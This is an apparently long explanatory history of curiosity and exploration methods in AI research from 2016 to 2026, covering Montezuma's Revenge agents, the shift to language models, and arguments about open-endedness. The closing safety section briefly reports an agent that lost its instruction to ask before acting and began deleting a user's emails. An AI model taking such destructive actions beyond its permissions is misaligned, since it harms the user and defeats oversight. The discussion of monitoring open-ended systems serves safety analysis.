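# How AI researchers' views on curiosity changed, 2016 to 2026

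## Montezuma's Revenge and the case for artificial curiosity, 2016 to 2019

Artificial curiosity is a group of AI methods that reward a learning system for encountering something new or hard to predict. The system computes this reward itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early version in 1991, but the idea spread slowly until around 2016, when groups at Google DeepMind, the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI applied it to video games that ordinary methods handled poorly. For a few years, curiosity seemed to many researchers like a missing ingredient of general AI, a single system that can learn most of the tasks people can. Researchers then turned their attention to large language models, which learn first from text written by people. Since 2024, some researchers have argued for bringing exploration back.

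Much of the early work used the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its test. By 2018, many people saw progress on this game as "synonymous with advances in exploration", according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*.

### The first room

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agent observes and acts on an environment. In an Atari game, the agent is the program that chooses joystick moves, the environment is the game, and the reward is usually the score. When a run of moves earns points, training makes those moves more likely.

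In Montezuma's Revenge, the player controls an explorer who starts on a platform in a room with a visible key. To reach the key, he must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross to another ladder, get past a rolling skull and climb up on the far side. He earns no points on the way, and he loses a life if he falls or touches the skull. The reward for reaching the key is sparse, meaning that it comes so rarely that random behaviour almost never finds it.

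Most agents nevertheless relied on random behaviour for exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. They usually took the action that looked best, but some fraction of the time they took a random one. An Atari joystick allows 18 different inputs, so the chance of producing a particular sequence of ten is about 1 in 3.6 trillion. Many sequences reach the key, so the real odds are much better, but still poor. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate at one key every few hundred thousand steps and one escape from the room every few million. Until the agent gets the first key, it has no reward to learn from. DQN, the DeepMind system that made Atari games a standard test for RL, got 0% of the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, and OpenAI noted that this was the only game where it did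 so badly.

### Counting visits to screens that never repeat

The obvious remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward that the agent computes for itself when it reaches an unfamiliar or unpredictable situation. In a small environment, the agent can count its visits to each state (each distinct situation) and receive a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. This method has good theoretical support, but in a video game the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count is zero and every screen looks equally new.

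Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to get a usable count anyway. They trained a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on all the screens so far. Let p be the probability the model gives to a screen, and p′ the probability it gives to the same screen after one more visit. If the model behaved like an honest tally of N visits out of n in total, then p would equal N/n and p′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). The model supplies p and p′, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. Solving them for N gives the pseudo-count:

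N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If the agent has seen a screen once in 100 steps, then p = 1/100, and after another visit p′ = 2/101. The top of the fraction is 1/100 × 99/101 = 99/10,100. The bottom is 2/101 − 1/100, which is also 99/10,100, so N = 1, which matches the true count. The formula becomes useful when a screen is new but looks like old ones. A model that generalises will already give such a screen some probability, so the pseudo-count is above zero even though the true count is zero.

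The bonus was 0.05 divided by the square root of (N + 0.01). It was 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 at N = 1 and about 0.005 at N = 100, so the agent soon gained little by staying.

On Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, Bellemare and colleagues found that pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real visit counts. But they were near zero for new events, grew in step with real visits and ranked rare and common events correctly. This made them accurate enough to guide exploration on Montezuma's Revenge, where most published agents averaged close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the team's agent learned to travel through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points, though the average was around 3,700 by OpenAI's account.

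Bellemare and colleagues also connected counting to the older idea of intrinsic motivation. Psychologists use the term for doing something for its own sake, and computer scientists had borrowed it for agents that seek surprise or learning. They proved that the information a density model gains from a screen is at most 1/N, where N is the screen's count, so the model can learn little from a screen with a high count. On this view, curiosity and counting measure much the same thing. A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), described "a recent resurgence" of intrinsic motivation in RL and attributed it largely to dissatisfaction with random exploration.

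### Prediction error and the noisy television

The other way to set a bonus is based on prediction. The agent predicts what will happen next, and the size of its error becomes its reward. Familiar places are easy to predict, so the agent gets more reward in new ones.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw. An agent in front of a television showing static can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning reward and never leaves. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and it is nearly as old as artificial curiosity. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first proposed solution to Schmidhuber's work of 1991. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error over time rather than the error itself. Static would then earn no reward, because no agent gets better at predicting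 it. The idea is sound, but in 2017 researchers knew of no computationally practical way to measure such progress in a large neural network.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried changing what the agent predicts. They gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It cannot predict the position of each leaf, so if it predicts pixels, it stays interested in the leaves forever, even though they don't affect anything it does. The agent needs a description of the scene that keeps whatever it can control or whatever can affect it, and leaves out the rest.

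Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) learns such a description from a side task:

1. One network turns the screen before an action and the screen after it into two short lists of numbers, called features.
2. A second network looks at both lists and infers which action the agent took. Training improves the two networks together, so the features come to hold whatever helps identify the action. The leaves do not help, and there is no pressure to keep them.
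3. A third network takes the features of the first screen and the action, and predicts the features of the next screen.
4. The curiosity reward is the squared error of that prediction, times a constant.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze in the shooting game Doom, not on Montezuma's Revenge. The maze had nine rooms and a single reward for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, the agent with ICM always learned to reach it, while the same agent without curiosity never did. An earlier curiosity method scored 46%, though it used a different learning algorithm. From 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in 66% of its runs, but each method had only three runs. When the researchers replaced 40% of the image with static, ICM kept its perfect score at the shorter distance, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

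They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, presumably because dying kept it from seeing new scenery. It never got past a pit that takes a precise series of 15 to 20 key presses to clear. Because it never saw what was beyond the pit, it received no novelty bonus for getting there, so novelty bonuses can also be sparse when new scenery is hard enough to reach.

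ICM's protection against static covers only noise that the agent cannot influence. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. Because the noise then depended on the agent's actions, learning slowed drastically, even with ICM-style features.

The television in a maze was a constructed example, but the same problem arose in Montezuma's Revenge itself. Researchers often run Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. This stops agents from memorising a winning sequence, but it also means that an agent at the edge of a room cannot know whether its next step will take it through. Burda and colleagues found that an agent with a bonus for prediction error settled into stepping back and forth between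 two rooms, earning the bonus each time, and averaged 400 points.

### Random network distillation

Their own method, random network distillation (RND), does not predict what happens next. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. The predictor network is trained to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent visits. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the predictor does well on familiar screens and badly on strange ones. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

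Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test whether the predictor would eventually copy the target perfectly, leaving no error to identify new inputs. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on that other digit fell only as the number of examples increased, so ordinary training did not teach it to copy the target everywhere.

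The agent stuck between two rooms shows why this helps. It cannot predict which room comes next, but RND's bonus depends only on the current screen. The agent has seen both rooms many times, so the bonus fades. A bonus based on pseudo-counts would fade for the same reason. OpenAI called RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem", which seems a little strong. Randomness in what happens next does no harm, because the target network always gives the same output for the same image. But each frame of real static is a new image, so the bonus would last until the predictor had learned to handle static in general. Visit counts have the same weakness, as Pathak and colleagues had pointed out. A pseudo-count rises in front of static only if the density model treats different frames of static as similar.

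Burda and colleagues also let the curiosity reward carry on across games. RL agents normally treat the end of a game as the end of all reward, which discourages risks such as jumping towards a secret room. With the change, dying only meant replaying the familiar opening, where little was new. The game's own points still stopped at "game over", since otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

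RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the average human and a previous best of 3,700. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first method to beat the human average without using human demonstrations or the game's internal memory. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and in one long run an agent found all of them and finished the first level with 17,500 points. Agents trained only on the bonus, without the game's score, still found more than half of the rooms.

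Curiosity accounted for only part of this result. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without the bonus, compared with DQN's zero, because with many copies of the game running at once, chance finds the first key often enough for learning to start. The bonus roughly tripled that score, but the story of the first room overstates its role, since the algorithm also made progress without it. The bonus's effect varied across the five other hard games in the study. It raised the average on Venture from 0 to 1,859 but made no real difference on Solaris. On Pitfall, a jungle game where many actions lose a few points, neither agent found any positive reward. Later work found that bonuses helped little across other Atari games.

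RND also struggled with long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up, and the last room is behind two doors. To have two keys left at the end, an agent has to skip easier doors and give up the points for opening them. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, and Burda and colleagues concluded that this kind of long-range exploration was "beyond the reach of our method". Researchers have kept refining RND. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), for example, draws the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it.

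### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Within weeks, a group at Uber AI Labs had scores far higher than RND's. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) starts from two problems with exploration bonuses. The first is detachment. An agent standing between two mazes might explore half of the western one, then wander by chance into the eastern one and finish that. The path back to the unexplored half is no longer new, so following it earns no bonus, and the network may have forgotten how to get there. The second problem, derailment, arises because agents explore by adding randomness to everything they do. If a promising spot lies at the end of a long and exact series of moves, the randomness throws the agent off course before it arrives.

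Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a tiny grey image, 11 by 8 pixels in one example, and treats screens that shrink to the same image as one place, or "cell". It keeps an archive of the best route found so far to each cell. It repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it without exploring on the way, takes random actions from there, and adds any new cells to the archive. In the Atari experiments, it returned to a cell by loading a saved copy of the game at that point. Once this search has found good routes, a second phase trains a neural network to imitate them while the experimenters add randomness to the game, so that the final agent can cope when the game does not unfold exactly as expected.

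The scores rose over the next two years as the group improved the second phase. They depend heavily on whether the cells came from shrunken images or from facts chosen for this game, namely the room, the level, the explorer's position and the keys in hand. A longer paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), followed the announcement. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues then released *First return, then explore* (2020), which *Nature* published in 2021.

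| Mean score on Montezuma's Revenge | Cells from shrunken images | Cells from game-specific facts |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, November 2018 | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Lehman and colleagues, December 2018, with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| *Go-Explore*, January 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020, without loading saved games | no result given | 97,728 |

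For comparison, human experts averaged 34,900 and the human world record stood at about 1.2 million.

Not everyone accepted this as a solution. Julian Togelius, who works on AI for games, told The Register (*Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest*, 2018) that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL problem overboard" and just searches, exploiting a game that behaves the same way every time and can be reset at will. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics company Kindred AI added that the real world does not behave so consistently and cannot be reset.

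Lehman and colleagues replied that most RL takes place in simulators anyway, and that researchers should make use of a simulator's ability to save its state, provided the finished agent can handle randomness. They conceded that RND still held the record for the version of the game that is also random during training. Ecoffet and colleagues later answered the objection by training a network to travel back to each cell by playing, without saved games. It averaged 97,728 points, which showed that the method could beat earlier agents without resets. Resets had still helped a lot, since the comparable score with them was about 18 times higher, and the version without them also relied on the game-specific facts.

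A test with a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a particular shelf, gave better evidence for the diagnosis behind Go-Explore. An agent with a count-based bonus, using the same cells as Go-Explore, never succeeded in a billion frames. It got a bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves with a fiftieth of the experience, and the trained arm then succeeded in 99% of trials. Both methods used the same definition of novelty, so the difference in results must come from what they did with it.

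### What researchers expected curiosity to contribute

The papers on exploration bonuses claimed less about general AI than their later reputation might suggest. Bellemare and colleagues took their result on Montezuma's Revenge as evidence that pseudo-counts are useful for exploration.

Pathak and colleagues also saw curiosity as "a way of learning new skills which might come handy" later on. Their example was a three-year-old in a playground, who keeps busy and learns even though college, a job and a house are much too far off to serve as rewards. Their experiments lend this some support. An agent that had explored one Doom maze out of curiosity alone learned a second maze faster than an agent starting fresh. The evidence from Mario was mixed. Skills from the first level carried over to the third, but further training on the third level with curiosity alone made the agent worse, because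 it got stuck, ran out of new things to see and gradually lost what it knew.

OpenAI thought curiosity could remove the need to design a reward for every task. By then researchers had large collections of simulated environments, and an agent with one general-purpose curiosity reward might pick up "a basic level of competency in a wide range of environments". OpenAI tested agents without any game reward in more than 50 environments. Some seemed to play at random, while others reached the game's actual goal. The successes were probably due in part to game design, since people make games so that progress brings new things to look at. One agent played bowling well, and OpenAI thought this was because the scoreboard flashed unpredictably after a strike.

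*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by researchers who study child development, made a stronger claim about humans, calling curiosity mechanisms "essential to learning and development". If that is true of children, it is a reason to try curiosity in machines, although machines might be able to get the same knowledge some other way.

The strongest claim about general intelligence in these years came from the Uber group, and it was about exploration rather than curiosity. Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that remembering places, returning to them and exploring from there "may be a key to improving our ability to create generally intelligent agents". Their algorithm, Go-Explore, is programmed to look for new places and gives the agent no curiosity reward for finding them. The group had just argued that curiosity bonuses were a poor way to make agents explore.

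## Why attention moved to language models, 2019 to 2023

Researchers designed curiosity methods for agents that start with no knowledge. An agent new to Montezuma's Revenge does not know that keys open doors or that skulls are dangerous, so it has to learn everything by acting. A large language model (LLM) starts with much more knowledge. It is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. This first stage of training, called pretraining, needs no rewards or exploration because people have already written the text. To predict well, the network has to pick up much of what the writers knew, probably including what keys are for. An agent's priors are the knowledge or habits it already has when it starts a task.

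LLMs such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) soon handled a wide range of language tasks. That success would probably have drawn researchers away from Atari games anyway, but work on exploration had also run into problems.

### Doubts about the bonuses

The record scores on Montezuma's Revenge came from different learning algorithms trained for different lengths of time, so it was hard to tell how much the bonuses contributed. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues reported a first attempt to measure this in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (August 2019). They presented the full study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, at a conference in 2020. The group included Marc Bellemare, the first author of the original paper on pseudo-counts.

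All the agents used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. They differed only in how they explored. Four received a bonus, which came from versions of the pseudo-count in two agents, from ICM in one and from RND in one. Two others had no bonus. One sometimes took a random action, and the other, NoisyNets, had random noise in its network's weights.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far more than random actions. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. On the six other games researchers considered hardest to explore, random actions did about as well as any bonus, and on Gravitar they did clearly better. Across 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others. Only NoisyNets did better than random actions overall.

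Venture is a good example of what had changed. In this game, Burda and colleagues' agent scored nothing without RND and made a large gain with it. Rainbow, after 50 million frames, averaged 1,435 with RND and 1,460 with random actions. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggested that this may be because Rainbow stores its past experience and replays the most instructive moments more often. If a random move leads to a reward once, the agent can learn from that moment many times, without needing a bonus to return to it.

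They also retuned two of the bonuses on five other games, in case the usual practice of tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had affected the results, and found much the same thing. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. The study left out other improvements that had accompanied RND, so it did not test each published system at its best. It did show that adding a bonus to a good agent did not reliably improve it.

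### Agent57

In March 2020, DeepMind had what looked like a rebuttal. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, described the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Novelty was part of its reward:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The novelty bonus is the product of two measures. The first compares the current situation with earlier ones in the same game and resets with each new game. The second is a factor between 1 and 5 based on RND's error, which shrinks over the whole of training. The agent learns 32 ways of playing, each with its own β and its own discount factor, which sets how much distant rewards count. Before each game, a selection algorithm picks one of the 32, and over time it favours those that have recently scored well. This lets the agent explore a lot in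 one game and hardly at all in another, which deals with the complaint that bonuses do harm where they aren't needed.

In DeepMind's announcement, Puigdomènech and colleagues presented this as progress towards general intelligence. They wrote that an agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of tasks "is classified as intelligent".

The result still did not keep attention on curiosity, and the team's own comparisons suggest part of the reason. An agent with the selection algorithm but no novelty bonus beat the human benchmark on 54 games and had a higher average score than Agent57. The team's previous agent, which had the bonus but not the selection algorithm, beat the benchmark on 51. Curiosity helped with the last few games, but so did other things. In Skiing, for example, the player receives the whole reward at the end of the run, and an agent without any bonus could pass the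 benchmark if it had a high enough discount factor.

Agent57 also needed a lot of play to learn. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames per second. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) kept the novelty bonus and improved the agent, which then passed the benchmark on all 57 games in 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. So DeepMind was still working on curiosity two years after Agent57, when much of the field was working on other topics.

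A faster agent still had to learn every game from nothing, and being good at Montezuma's Revenge did not help it use a web browser. Atari had also lost some of its appeal as a challenge. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought Agent57 had probably resolved one of the forecasts in a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. DeepMind's team said the result "by no means marks the end of Atari research", but no game in the set still defeated every agent.

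### What human players already know

People can learn games like these in minutes. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) set out to measure how much of that speed comes from priors. Three of them, Pulkit Agrawal, Deepak Pathak and Alexei Efros, had helped create ICM the year before.

Researchers built a game that resembled Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, and paid people online to finish it without instructions. They then redrew the game in ways that hid familiar cues but kept the rules and layout the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

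| What the redrawn game hid | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same surfaces, with no two looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| What each object is and where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and visited nine times as many positions as in the original. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay.

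For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained RL agents on a smaller game. Standard methods failed, but an agent with ICM's curiosity reward finished it in about 4 million actions, while people needed about 3,000. When the researchers changed the textures, people needed 6,500 actions, but the agent took about as long as before because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders to rely on in either version.

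The core of the argument from priors is that curiosity let the agent finish a game it would otherwise have failed, but left it more than a thousand times slower than people. Priors about objects explain only part of that gap, because people remained far faster even after the textures changed. People still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and they may also be better learners.

Dubey and colleagues also found a case where priors hurt performance. They made a simple game with a visible princess and hidden rewards. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

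### Learning Minecraft from video

Text can tell an agent that trees provide wood, but it does not teach the agent to move a mouse. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI looked for prior knowledge of how to act in videos of Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things from them. Their agents used a mouse and keyboard and acted 20 times a second. Even to get one log from a tree directly in front of it, an agent has to attack 60 times in a row. If it has a 50% chance of attacking at each step, its chance of doing so is about 1 in 10¹⁸.

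Online videos do not record which keys the player pressed, so Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software logged their actions. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it, as a network in ICM does. They then used their network to label about 70,000 hours of video, and trained another network to imitate the players.

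They then used RL to teach agents to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20. The agents got a reward for each item they needed on the way. The results depended on where RL started:

- From scratch, the agent got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
- From the network trained on all the videos, it learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt iron.
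- From the same network after extra training on videos of the early part of the game, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

People with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%. The last agent also depended on a penalty for drifting too far from the behaviour it had learned from video. Without the penalty, it got stuck on basic items, probably because it forgot later skills before it could use them.

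Baker and colleagues called what the network had learned "exploration priors". An agent that sometimes acts like a Minecraft player finds rewards that random key presses would never reach, and RL can then make those successes more common. They did not compare this agent with one that had a curiosity bonus, so the experiment only shows that human data beats starting from scratch with ordinary RL. But a bonus might not have helped much, because the first log, like the ground beyond the pit in Super Mario Bros., is very hard to reach by chance.

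### Asking a language model what is interesting

Human data also offered a replacement for the novelty formulas. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argued that every such formula fails once an agent tries to maximise it, because there are easy ways to score well. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial variations. Rewarding progress in learning, as Schmidhuber had proposed, does not solve this, because an agent could make progress forever by learning to lay out silverware in slightly different ways. Zhang and colleagues proposed asking an LLM what is interesting instead, since its training text contains so much writing about what people find interesting or boring.

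The researchers tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent could practise 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood. There were also 90 boring tasks, such as collecting three pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. One agent practised tasks at random. A second favoured tasks on which its success rate was changing. A third did the same, but GPT-3 also classified tasks as interesting or boring, based on what the agent could already do. The program then made the boring ones a thousand times less likely to come up.

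The three agents learned 3, 9 and 14 of the interesting tasks, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. With boring tasks included, the second agent learned 55 and the third learned 82, even though the third had hardly practised the boring ones.

This was a fairly easy test for GPT-3. The researchers had made the boring tasks by changing the numbers in interesting ones, and their prompt included examples of the judgement they wanted. The method also worked when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones, but these were also variations on tasks from a known list. In a follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), an LLM also invents tasks, writes them as code and checks that each is interestingly different from the most similar earlier ones.

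Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune wrote *First return, then explore*, the Go-Explore paper in *Nature*. Ecoffet and Huizinga later worked on Video PreTraining, Lehman and Stanley on OMNI, and Clune on both. They were still working on exploration, but now they used human data to guide it.

### Later explanations

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, has since been blunter about the games period. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called it "a bit of a misstep" and said OpenAI had made it too. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. He now considers that work "way too early". An agent that clicks and types at random on a web page hardly ever earns a reward, so it can use enormous amounts of computing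 power and learn nothing. Developers now start from an LLM when they train agents for this kind of work.

This is the same problem agents face in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Curiosity researchers added rewards, but Karpathy would give the agent enough ability beforehand that it sometimes earns the task's real rewards. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point in his essay *The Second Half* (April 2025). He wrote that RL researchers had concentrated on algorithms, but that priors turned out to matter more.

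Both men already knew that LLMs had worked, so their accounts are weak evidence of what researchers believed in 2019. Karpathy remembers having been suspicious of games all along, because he could not see how they would lead to an AI that does an accountant's job, so he was not describing a change of mind. He also thinks that pretraining makes LLMs rely too much on what they remember, and that agents built on them are therefore not very good at going beyond what is on the internet.

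### The case for exploration in 2022

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, had raised a similar worry while the move to LLMs was under way. They wrote that the research behind the leading models was trying to achieve "generality without exploration".

Jiang and colleagues defined exploration broadly, as the search for the most useful data to learn from, so the term covers systems that predict text as well as those that play games. Any fixed collection of text leaves things out and becomes dated. A fixed simulator is limited in a similar way, because an agent can find only what the designers made possible. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a novelty bonus may lead the agent to the rarer parts of the game, but it cannot add new ones. They concluded that a system must keep looking for new data and environments to become more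 general.

Learning from whatever data comes in during use is not enough, they argued. Suppose a shopping assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It goes there more often, learns mostly from those visits, gets better at using Amazon and eventually stops looking anywhere else. To avoid this, they proposed choosing new tasks by a score, which in simplified form is:

score = learning potential + diversity − distance from useful tasks

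Learning potential is high if the system does badly at a task but could improve quickly. Diversity measures how much the task differs from those the search has already found. Grounding, the last term, keeps the search close to examples of tasks that people care about.

This only partly answers the argument from priors. Jiang and colleagues were right that someone has to choose the data, but in the Minecraft example the developers chose it. Their agent learned to smelt iron after they picked out videos of the early game. If collecting web pages or selecting videos counts as exploration, LLMs already depended on a great deal of it, and that definition does not settle whether the AI has to do any of it itself. It gives even less reason to think that the AI needs a reward for novelty.

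Their proposal also relies on priors. They expected an ungrounded search through possible tasks to produce mostly broken programs and nonsense. They left open how much prior knowledge to use, since too much could keep the search away from unfamiliar tasks that would teach the system more. OMNI fits their formula quite well. It uses changes in the agent's success rate as a sign of learning potential, and an LLM to judge whether a task is different and worthwhile.

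Their case is strongest for problems that nobody has solved or written about, where human data may not contain the answer and, as with the princess, may mislead. They offered no experiment showing that an LLM would need to explore to solve such problems. At the time, research on how performance grows with training data suggested that more human text would keep improving LLMs, so developers had an easier option to try first.

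## The arguments for open-endedness and learning from experience, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, forecasts suggested that developers might soon run out of good human text, so relying on more of it looked less safe. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), Tim Rocktäschel and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that an AI could not outdo people at a wide range of tasks unless it could keep making discoveries. This was a stronger claim than Rocktäschel had made in 2022, when he argued that general AI would need exploration.

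### A definition of open-endedness

An open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. Hughes and colleagues call these things artifacts. An artifact might be an aircraft design, a proof or the latest version of a game-playing program. The observer sees the artifacts one at a time and tries to predict later ones.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

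- **Novelty:** for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stopped learning at any point, there would always be harder artifacts to come.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more artifacts the observer has seen, the better it predicts the later ones.

The noisy television that trapped curious agents fails this test. Suppose it shows one of four pictures each second, at random. An observer assigns each picture a probability, and its error is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it assigned to the picture that appeared. If it starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, its average error is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25. After watching long enough, it gives each picture 1/4, and the average falls to 2. The observer has learned something, but the picture a year from now is never harder to predict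 than the next one, so there is no novelty.

If someone keeps switching the television to channels with new, arbitrary mixtures of pictures, each switch may surprise the observer. But knowing the old channels does not help the observer predict the next one, so the television fails on learnability instead.

Whether a system's output is new and learnable depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien who knew far more about flight might find nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering could find them both new and learnable.

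The conditions are very strict if taken literally, since a single artifact that taught the observer nothing would break the second one. Hughes and colleagues apply them more loosely to real systems. They count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because its successive versions kept finding moves that surprised experts, and people who studied those moves played better against it. Another DeepMind agent, AdA, trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

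An open-ended system doesn't need a curious agent. Biological evolution can be open-ended, and it has no drive to seek novelty. Hughes and colleagues do list exploration bonuses, such as pseudo-counts and RND, among the ways to guide an agent. They also suggest a more general version, a "proxy observer" inside the system that steers it towards things the real observer would find new and learnable. They would now use a model trained on human data as the proxy observer, much as OMNI used GPT-3.

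### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any person, so it would have to find some solutions that people had not. People find new solutions by building on earlier discoveries, and Hughes and colleagues think a superhuman AI would have to do this too. For the AI to be useful and safe, people must also be able to understand what it finds, so its discoveries must be both novel and learnable.

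The first step is hard to dispute, but it does not establish the conclusion. An AI could be better than everyone at today's tasks, and so superhuman, but then stop improving and making discoveries. Or it could keep making discoveries that no person could understand. Hughes and colleagues have good reasons for not wanting such a system, but these do not show that nobody could build one.

They also argued that LLMs were not open-ended. An LLM learns from a fixed collection of data, so an observer who could model all of that data would eventually stop being surprised by the LLM. No human can do that, and they conceded that an LLM may seem open-ended to a person who forgets old material as new material arrives. As evidence that LLMs still lacked something, they cited poor performance on planning tasks, but this kind of evidence goes out of date quickly.

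Hughes and colleagues do not rule out solving the problem with a larger collection of text. Any superhuman AI will have learned from some set of data, so in principle someone could have collected that set beforehand. They think this is unlikely to be efficient, because people seldom write down the whole process by which an idea develops, including the failures. An AI that proposes hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results would produce the missing record itself. This argument presents open-endedness as the fastest route to superhuman AI, which is more plausible than the claim in the paper's title that it is essential.

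### Surprise as a safety problem

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, accept the definition but argue that it implies a safety problem. If a system keeps producing artifacts that are harder to predict, a safety check today covers only the kinds of artifact that the checker can foresee. For example, a system that makes scientific discoveries might produce a hundred harmless ones and later one that makes it easier to build a biological weapon.

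They contrast this with ordinary RL, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting what the agent will do. An open-ended system may have no fixed goal, and guidance that worked early on may stop working as the system and its environment change. They propose continuous monitoring, limits on how much each artifact may differ from the last, and tests that change with the system.

Hughes and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design", and that directing one towards a goal while keeping it open-ended was an unsolved problem. Their definition gives people some protection, since a system no longer counts as open-ended if nobody can learn from its discoveries. But a discovery that people understand may still be dangerous.

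The definition shows that surprises continue, but not that they become more harmful. As evidence of harm, the 2026 version of the paper by Sheth and colleagues cites existing agents. One had instructions to ask before acting, lost them when its working memory filled up, and began deleting its user's emails. That was a failure of control, but the agent was trying to finish an ordinary task, not looking for anything new.

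### The era of experience

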